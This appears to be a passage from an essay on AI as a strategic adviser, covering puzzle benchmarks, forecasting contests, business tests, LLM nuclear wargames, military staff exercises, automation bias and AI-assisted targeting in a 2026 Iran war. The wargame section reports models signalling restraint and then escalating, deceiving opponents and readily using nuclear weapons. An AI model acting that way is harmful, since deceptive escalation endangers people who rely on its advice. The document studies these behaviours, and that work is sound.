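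Komodo was also poorly suited to the task. An ordinary engine evaluates each move as if its opponent will make the best reply. When it is a knight down, it rates every move as bad, and little in its calculations favours the one most likely to confuse a human. The volunteers who develop Leela, a free neural-network engine, have since trained versions for handicap games. These account for human mistakes, avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated. Even the version that starts without its queen, the most powerful piece, wins many fast games against club players, though grandmasters with time to think are much harder for it to beat.

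How much skill can make up for material depends on the opponent. A club player with an extra queen still makes enough mistakes to lose, while a grandmaster with an extra knight mostly doesn't. This supports Ernest Davis's doubt about whether greater intelligence always brings greater power, but it also shows that skill can overcome a very large disadvantage in resources when the side with more resources is careless. A better adviser might likewise make up for the cabinet's shortage of ships against careless officers, but not against competent ones.

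## How AI performs where rules and scores are not given

Chess programs are given the rules and a definite way to determine who has won, but strategists often can't count on having either. Researchers have tried AI in five settings that remove some of this information, though none removes all of it.

| Setting | Rules | Opponents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle games without instructions | Fixed, but the player has to discover them | None | Fixed, but hidden at first |
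| Forecasting tournaments | Whatever governs real events | None who react to the forecast | How well forecasts matched what happened |
| Running a business | Mostly known laws, prices and contracts | Competitors, suppliers and customers | Mainly profit |
| Simulated nuclear crises | A known list of actions with uncertain effects | Another AI model | Territory |
| Military staff exercises | A scenario and military doctrine | People playing the enemy, in some exercises | The opinion of umpires or instructors |

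### Puzzles without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players try actions on a grid of coloured squares and must work out what each action does and what finishes the level. According to ARC Prize (2026), the games reward learning on the spot, exploring efficiently and setting one's own goals when the objective isn't clear. At launch, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

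Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in early July and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100% in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

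The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one uses the developer's own software, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that GPT-5.6 had struggled to learn over time partly because the test software discarded its reasoning and cut off older parts of the history. The standard setup allows a fairer comparison between companies. But a government that used AI for strategy would have no reason to limit its memory in this way, so the adapted scores are probably a better guide to what such a system could do.

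GPT-6 Astra also learned from very little practice. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. It could work out an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves, whereas the Stratego program played millions of practice games. This weakens the argument that machines can master only what they can rehearse extensively.

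However, no opponent contests the rules in these puzzles. The player doesn't know the rules at first, but they stay the same while the player tests them, and the puzzle eventually shows that the level is complete. If the cabinet sent a boat close to the rival's patrols to find out when they would open fire, the patrol captains would report it, and the rival could change their orders the next day.

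The ability also varies widely between models. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. The software around a model can make up for much of the difference. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an open-source entry from Tufa Labs, which can run offline, won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

### Forecasting real events

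Forecasting tournaments test predictions of real-world events, which don't follow a given set of rules. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought much of the error in such forecasts was impossible to remove, so the best human forecasters were already near the limit of possible accuracy.

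The evidence then available suggested that AI had not even caught up. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in each season:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
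|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well. A score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did.

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equal, because the true gap, estimated from that figure, could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points in the professionals' favour to about 6 in the bots'. But the result makes it very unlikely that the 20-point gap of 2025 still exists.

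Individual people did somewhat better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far below the team of the ten best bots. Adding weaker advisers can make the combined answer worse, which is a risk of consulting many AI systems at once, as Hill and Blair suggest doing for military plans.

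AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. On 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the best human's 621, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished in the top two places, the first time an AI had won the contest. Rankings in open contests can mislead, because many people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, but was also 37th of the 51 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

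De Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a different test, which compares AI with superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments).

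Critics think the second test partly measures how well forecasters copy the market. Many of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the results up to 11 August and found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price it received. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came closest. If both mostly follow the market, they will get similar scores, even though one might do much better than the other without it.

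Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes a related objection in *Not So Fast*. It argues that in one case about the US Federal Reserve, the superforecasters barely changed their estimate while markets reacted to news, and the superforecasters were right. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, and one case proves little. But the objection matters for strategy because a cabinet in a secret crisis may have no market price to consult.

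Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, though only just. A tie could mean that AI has reached a ceiling near the level of the best people, or that it is passing that level on its way up. The next few seasons should help show which is happening, but the questions cover more than geopolitics. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives typical examples from the 297 questions scored that season, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March.

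Forecasting such questions is easier than making the predictions a strategist needs. Somebody has already decided what to ask, the answer arrives within months, and the forecast usually has little effect on the event. The cabinet wants to know whether the rival will fire if the convoy sails and what it will do if the ships stay in port. The cabinet can only ever learn one of those answers, because it can't do both. The rival can also learn what the cabinet expects and do something else.

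### Running a business

Companies give AI a clearer score than governments do, and they mostly agree on the rules. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, by Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and colleagues (Harvard Business Review, 2024), describes an early test in which students, executives and OpenAI's GPT-4o each ran a simulated car company. GPT-4o beat the human players on most measures, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than the best human players. It had optimized the company for current conditions and coped badly when demand suddenly collapsed, as happened in the pandemic.

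Both results can be true because good performance in normal years isn't the same as survival. Suppose an AI manager earns 12 in a normal year and a human manager earns 9. Each year has a 10% chance of a crash, in which neither earns anything. The human keeps the job after a crash, but the board dismisses the AI for good. Over ten years the human can expect to earn

10 × 0.9 × 9 = 81

while the AI can expect about 70, because it has only a 35% chance of lasting the whole decade. Anyone who looked only at normal years would hire the AI. A government faces the same problem when it judges an adviser on peacetime work and then relies on it in a war.

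In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real but very small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment called *Project Vend*. The model found suppliers and set prices, but it sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and the shop lost money. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better software mostly made a profit, though staff could still talk the system into bad deals.

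The customers were colleagues who enjoyed tricking the model, so they weren't typical shoppers. This makes the test more useful for strategy, since rivals and negotiating partners also look for ways to exploit whoever they deal with. The early failures are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, and running a shop is mostly operational work. Anthropic had already decided that the shop should make money, so the model didn't have to choose between profit and another aim, or decide whether the company should be selling snacks.

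### Simulated nuclear crises

Wargames between language models come closer to the convoy decision, because each side faces an opponent that responds. An early study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models as the leaders of simulated countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. According to Payne, they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario described the situation.

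These studies used models that are now old, and they mostly left out the long exchanges in which states build reputations. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and included such exchanges in a simulation of a nuclear crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

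The players led two fictional states modelled loosely on the early Cold War. One had the better nuclear forces and the other the larger army. On each turn, a model went through three phases:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and gave its confidence.
3. It chose a public signal of what it intended to do and, separately, a private action.

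Both sides then acted at the same time. A model could announce restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and then hold back. It chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne described these actions to the models in words and hid the numbers that ranked them. The software also sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model knew this was an accident.

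Claude won most often overall, but the results changed when a scenario had a deadline. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

| Model | All games | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 wins, 4 losses (67%) | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 wins, 6 losses (50%) | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 wins, 8 losses (33%) | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) |

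These percentages come from very few games. If deadlines had no effect, splits at least as uneven as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each occur by chance about 6% of the time. The two results also aren't independent, since three of Claude's four losses under a deadline were to GPT-5.2. Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios also had different stories from the others. In one, the players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent finished its preparations, which would encourage escalation with or without a deadline.

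What the models did and wrote is more informative than their win rates. When the stakes were low, Claude built trust by matching its actions to its signals 84% of the time. At intermediate levels, around the threshold of nuclear use, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Its opponents could see this history but didn't adjust to it.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. Under a deadline, its reputation for caution became an advantage. In one game against Gemini, it threatened a nuclear attack on turn 18 but attacked only with conventional weapons. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes (on military targets in the disputed area), and an accident turned these into an all-out nuclear attack. Gemini had predicted another conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats.

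All three models usually predicted their opponents fairly well, because the past was usually a good guide. They failed badly when an opponent broke its own pattern, sometimes just after they had identified the danger. This failure would worry a cabinet more than a poor average would, because a forecaster with an excellent record over eighteen turns could still be disastrously wrong on the nineteenth. People make this mistake too, so it doesn't show that machines are worse.

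### Why no model made a concession

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's less severe actions to that level. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

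The scoring makes this less surprising. Each action had a hidden value. Territory, which stood for strategic advantage in general, moved towards the side that chose the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two values. "Major conventional operations" had a value of 80 and "minimal concession" a value of −5, so a state that conceded while its rival attacked would lose territory in proportion to a gap of 85. If it attacked too, the gap would be zero. A five-point lead in territory won the game, and civilian deaths didn't count.

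The simulation thus had a score, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. A concession couldn't improve a player's score unless the other side conceded even more, and no bargain like the joint patrols in the convoy crisis could help both players. Players also couldn't decide that the territory was less important than they had thought and still win.

Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in its four games without a deadline against other models, even as it lost them all, and its private reasoning put avoiding escalation ahead of regaining territory. When it played itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

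Payne suspects that this restraint came from training in which people rate a model's answers, since raters tend to prefer answers that seem harmless. On this view, the training sets a threshold that enough pressure can overcome. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this explanation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a reason for the opposite tendency, toward escalation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so these rarely reach the texts models learn from. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is nuclear war.

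Whichever explanation is right, the course of the crisis depended partly on which models were playing. In the scenario about keeping allies, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and ended after 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played a long game against itself. A government that chose one of these models as its adviser would also be choosing how much risk to run, perhaps without knowing it. If the government tested the model without a deadline, the model could also look far more cautious than it would be with one.

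The models sometimes questioned what they were told. In the scenario that called for decisive nuclear action, Claude pointed out that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate. It began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and it later won the game. In another game of the same scenario, Gemini accepted the warning without question and chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4.

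Panda and Reddie's main objection is that a game between models isn't a substitute for a wargame with people. They argue that wargames exist largely to study human judgement, and that language models playing each other produce evidence about language models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how presidents would behave, but it matters much less for predicting what a machine would do if it had the decision. There, the more serious gap is that no people played Payne's game, so nobody knows whether human players with the same instructions and scoring would have conceded more often.

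Payne's simulation includes a responding opponent, deception, reputation and accidents, which few other tests combine. It leaves out allies who act independently, voters, the chance to propose moves that aren't on the list, and any doubt about who has won. Payne expected newer models to quickly replace the three it tested, and by late 2026 none of those three is among the leaders.

### Plans made by military staffs

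Armed forces have tested AI on military planning but publish little about the results. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design for a system that would carry planning from mission analysis to the choice of a course of action. They note that military secrecy and companies' commercial interests still limit public evaluations of complete systems of this kind. Their paper does not include a trial against human planners.

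*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that suggest how such planning can go wrong. Officers used Donovan, a system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. In the first exercise, students had to recommend a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, which fits the pattern in the early wargames. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The instructor noticed this and remarked that students had stopped raising Taiwan once it was less prominent in the news.

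In the second exercise, a team planning for the US Army's Pacific command asked Donovan for a plan early in the game. The plan looked sound but didn't account for the resources the team had. The players took about 30 minutes to discover this, and even then one of them defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The first exercise is weak evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that language models can't perform abduction, since the students missed Taiwan too. The instructor noticed the omission partly because earlier classes had raised it. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and a more direct question, such as what else China might be preparing for, might well have prompted the model to bring it up. The second exercise is more troubling because the model missed a constraint that any competent staff should check. Even so,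 GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

Neither exercise compared a machine's plan with one that people had made alone. A better test would give the same problem to several staffs with AI, several without it and an AI system working by itself. Experienced officers would then assess the plans without knowing where each came from. This test would be easy to arrange, and the officers would catch plans that ignored fuel or ammunition. However, they might reject an original plan that would have worked, which is also a risk with Hill and Blair's cross-checking.

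## Whether people who keep the final say still decide

The player who defended Donovan's plan because "the machine said it was okay" was trusting bad advice, and the other players found the fault within about half an hour. Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, asks what happens to officials whose machine nearly always gives good advice. The abstract of Smith's essay *The Death of Judgment?*, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), describes how officials might lose control through a series of sound decisions. The argument has roughly these steps:

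1. The machine's advice is reliably better than the official's own judgement.
2. Following the advice is therefore usually rational.
3. The institution demands reasons only from officials who depart from the advice.
4. Officials who nearly always follow it get little practice at judging, and the ability fades.
5. They keep the right to refuse, but can no longer tell when to use it.

Immanuel Kant blamed people's dependence on others' guidance largely on a lack of courage. Thomas Smith thinks this doesn't explain why officials defer, because each decision to defer was sensible when the official made it. Telling officials to be braver therefore won't help.

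A government could dispute the argument at several points, starting with the claim that the advice is reliably better. A few hundred past forecasts would show whether this is true for next month's oil price, but a cabinet has no comparable record for decisions about convoys. Officials have less reason to defer where the record is thin, though they may defer anyway if the system is excellent at everything they can check.

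An official could follow a machine's advice without giving up thinking. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and the official 70%. An official who overruled the machine just to stay in practice would make about 20 fewer correct decisions in every 100. The official could instead work through each problem alone, compare the answers and then follow the machine, which would only take more time.

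The demand for reasons is probably the easiest thing to change, and it can have a large effect. Say that an official who goes against the advice and turns out to be wrong suffers a penalty of 10, while one who follows bad advice suffers a penalty of 1, because "the system recommended it" is a good excuse. If p is the chance that the machine is wrong this time, dissent costs the official an expected 10 × (1 − p) and agreement costs p. Dissent is the safer choice for the official only when

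p > 10/11 ≈ 0.91

so the official would have to be 91% sure that the machine was wrong. With equal penalties, 50% would be enough.

Even officials with excellent judgement can apply it only to the questions that reach them. Thomas Smith warns that systems that prepare the record can determine which questions an official sees, and that a review of outcomes can't detect this. If the cabinet's system compares four ways to escort a convoy, ministers may choose the best of the four without discussing whether to send the convoy.

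### When people follow a machine's mistakes

Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation when one's own evidence should have prompted doubt. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, means rejecting machine advice that deserved trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared the two errors among cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and young members of the public in nine countries who had attended university.

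Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing, and the experimenters decided at random whether the advice was correct. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the answer against a guide.

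| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702, in 2022 | 236, in 2025 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice when it came | 18.2% | 8.3% |

With adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI (last row), cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the machine's advice. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Neither factor affected how often the public changed their answers.

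The 45% figures probably don't show widespread distrust. Each member of the public had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which gives about 1,560 trials with advice. The analysis contains 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Somebody who was right, heard correct advice and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The figures for automation bias don't have this problem, because they count only cases in which a participant changed a right answer to a wrong one.

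Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they can't prove it. The public gained three years of experience with chatbots between the two surveys, and the public participants scored barely above chance even when practising, so they had little reason to trust their own judgement. The experiment also differs from the case that worries Thomas Smith, because the advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An adviser that has been right in many crises may therefore be more dangerous in the next one than a mediocre adviser would be.

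Rejecting a machine's good advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Senior people may also respond to AI by slowing down to question it, as leaders did in the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis. Hill and Blair treat the delay as a drawback, but it is also some evidence against the idea that leaders approve whatever AI recommends. Still, a simulation with an unfamiliar tool can't show how the same people would behave after ten years of good advice, and participants who know others are watching have a reason to ask questions.

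How often people defer to a machine depends on the task, the time available and the machine's past accuracy, so no single rate applies everywhere. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60–80% of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong, several times the rate among the cadets. No published experiment has measured how often heads of government defer.

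### When a person and a machine do worse than the machine

Keeping a person in charge might still be worthwhile if people and AI together decided better than either alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

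Combining people with AI tended to improve results where people outperformed the AI and worsen them where the AI outperformed people. Performance also fell when the task was to make a decision and improved when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. Strategy involves both, so people might add more by drafting options with an AI than by choosing from a list it produced.

People can lower accuracy by overruling a machine. On a yes-or-no question, overruling it helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases they overrule. If the machine is right 90% of the time and people overrule a random tenth of its answers, they will spoil nine right answers for every wrong one they correct, and accuracy will fall to 82%. To improve on the machine, they need some sign of when it is wrong, such as a fact it wasn't given.

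Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with a newer kind of system in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 apparently failed to use most of what it could offer, much as human chess players stopped adding to their engines' play.

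These results count against the assumption that a person plus a machine is always the best team. They also show that many people don't defer to a better adviser, at least at first, so the decline that Thomas Smith describes is not automatic. But most of the experiments lasted about an hour and used questions whose answers the experimenters already knew, so they provide little evidence about habits that form over a career, or about decisions in which the machine's objective differs from the person's.

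### Fading skill, tired judgement and shared mistakes

The best evidence that skill fades comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where experienced doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% after. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so different patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall. It still suggests that dependence may show within months.

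Unlike searching for growths, strategic judgement is mostly not a matter of perception. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that military commanders develop what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation, by making decisions under uncertainty. They conclude that an army that lets AI do the synthesis deprives its future generals of the experience they need. This is plausible, but it assumes that commanders got that experience before AI. A minister who faces two major crises in a career gets little practice at strategy with or without AI.

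Judgement can also run short within a day. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, suggest treating it as a finite resource. They think human judgement can make opaque systems safer to use. In one of their examples, a system flags somebody as a threat, and a guard who looks at the video sees that the person is unarmed. The check works because it is quick and the guard has enough attention left to do it properly.

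Suppose a review team has ten hours of careful attention a day and needs 30 minutes to examine each recommendation. It can examine 20. If software raises the number of recommendations to 200 and the team divides its time equally, each gets three minutes, which may be too little to check any of them well. The team would probably do better to examine the 20 most dangerous cases fully and admit that nobody has reviewed the rest. How much people's judgement declines with use is less certain. Watchkeepers reliably miss more signals as a shift goes on, but when 23 laboratories tried to reproduce a well-known claim that willpower runs down with use in 2016, they found little support for it.

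Institutions that each check their advice carefully can still fail together if they rely on similar models. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this algorithmic monoculture, and worry that it removes the differences in outlook that help people notice deception and surprise. Suppose five allied governments each have an adviser that misses a rival's deception in 5% of crises. All five will miss the same deception about once in three million crises if the advisers fail independently, but once in twenty if they all run the same model. Each government's own record would look the same in both cases, so none could discover the danger by studying its own results.

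Buying models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This weakens the cross-checks that Hill and Blair propose. Human staffs also share errors, because their members have read the same books and attended the same colleges, but a rival can download a model and rehearse against it, which it can't do with a whole profession.

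### AI and targeting in the war with Iran

The largest test of human approval in war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with help from the Maven Smart System, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Maven matched forces to targets and generated plans of attack, including which munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

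A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure understates the time available for human review, because many people review targets at once and planners choose many fixed targets long before a war. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each target, on top of any checking done in earlier years.

On the first day, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. The Decoder, citing American newspapers, reports that the military had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

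The US government has been slow to explain what happened. Cohen of CNN reported that the first two stages of a standard damage assessment indicated American responsibility within a week of the strike, but months later leaders still hadn't ordered the third stage. In July, Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Experts commissioned by the UN's human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). In late November, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

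AI's part in the strike is much less certain. In September, Bloomberg reported on the unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. The headline goes further than the findings, which list reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

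Others blame people. Albergotti reported in March that the compound had probably been on a list that analysts built over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). A search of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school, so a better machine might have prevented the strike. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau argues that flawed intelligence was the more likely cause, and that analysts, lawyers and commanders all kept their roles (*Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle*, Global Security Review, 2026). In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, EconoTimes, 2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended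 the school as a target.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People probably made the original mistake, a machine may have passed it on, and a person approved the strike. Effective authority depends on whether anyone at the end of this chain could have refused for a good reason. If the reviewers expected the software to catch stale data, but it used the database without checking it, then the data went unchecked. Similar failures happen in organisations that have no AI. Maven probably sped up the work, and may have given staff the impression that the data had already been checked for errors.

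Critics of the process think that, more generally, people are approving targets faster than they can check them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to confirm that targets are legitimate is "exceedingly small". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control. Fecteau defends the process but also fears that reviewers may increasingly confirm a model's logic instead of challenging it. But nobody has published how long reviewers spent on each target or how often they refused one. A refusal rate close to zero could mean that reviewers rubber-stamped targets or that the system seldom proposed bad ones, and only a separate check of the targets could show which.

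The military has since changed the software and its procedures. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag anomalies, and reviewers get more public information about civilian activity. Maven still can't correct the official database by itself. These changes might well have saved the school, but they may also give reviewers more reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe.

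### What targeting can and cannot show about strategy

Choosing which building to hit is a tactical decision. President Trump gave the order to attack Iran, and none of these accounts suggests that an AI system recommended the war or set its aims. The strikes therefore provide no direct evidence about whether leaders defer to AI on strategy.

Targeting decisions and strategic decisions also differ in ways that affect deference. A targeting team handles many similar cases under time pressure, while a cabinet faces few and can often wait, so leaders have more time to judge. But they have much less chance of catching an error by checking a fact. Somebody could have found out beforehand whether a building was a school, but nobody could look up whether bombing would make Iran's government give way.

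Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British practice a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need. The policy question therefore brings strategy into individual targeting decisions, and there is no fixed rule for answering it that software could apply. If machines speed up the process so much that there is time only for the legal question, people will exercise less strategic judgement in the war, even though no machine has made a strategic decision.

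The number of targets also seems to have influenced how leaders saw the war. Feldstein thinks they confused speed and scale with victory, and that the systems aren't designed to assess whether more strikes bring success. By July the commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces, and few tanker crews dared to enter the Strait of Hormuz. American commanders had run short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan too, so the habit of measuring a war by what the military destroys is older than AI, though AI made that number much easier to increase.

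### Remedies for deference

Officials can commit to a view **before they see the machine's advice**. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested this on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first and could then revise, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though they didn't eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, which suggests busy officials would look for ways around them.

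In a cabinet, each minister could write down a forecast, a preferred option and the worst acceptable outcome before reading the AI system's paper. This would also create a record of how often the advice changed minds. The method fails if AI wrote the briefing behind the ministers' first views, so at least one small team would need to write its own account from the raw reports. People can also become attached to their first answer and reject good advice, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

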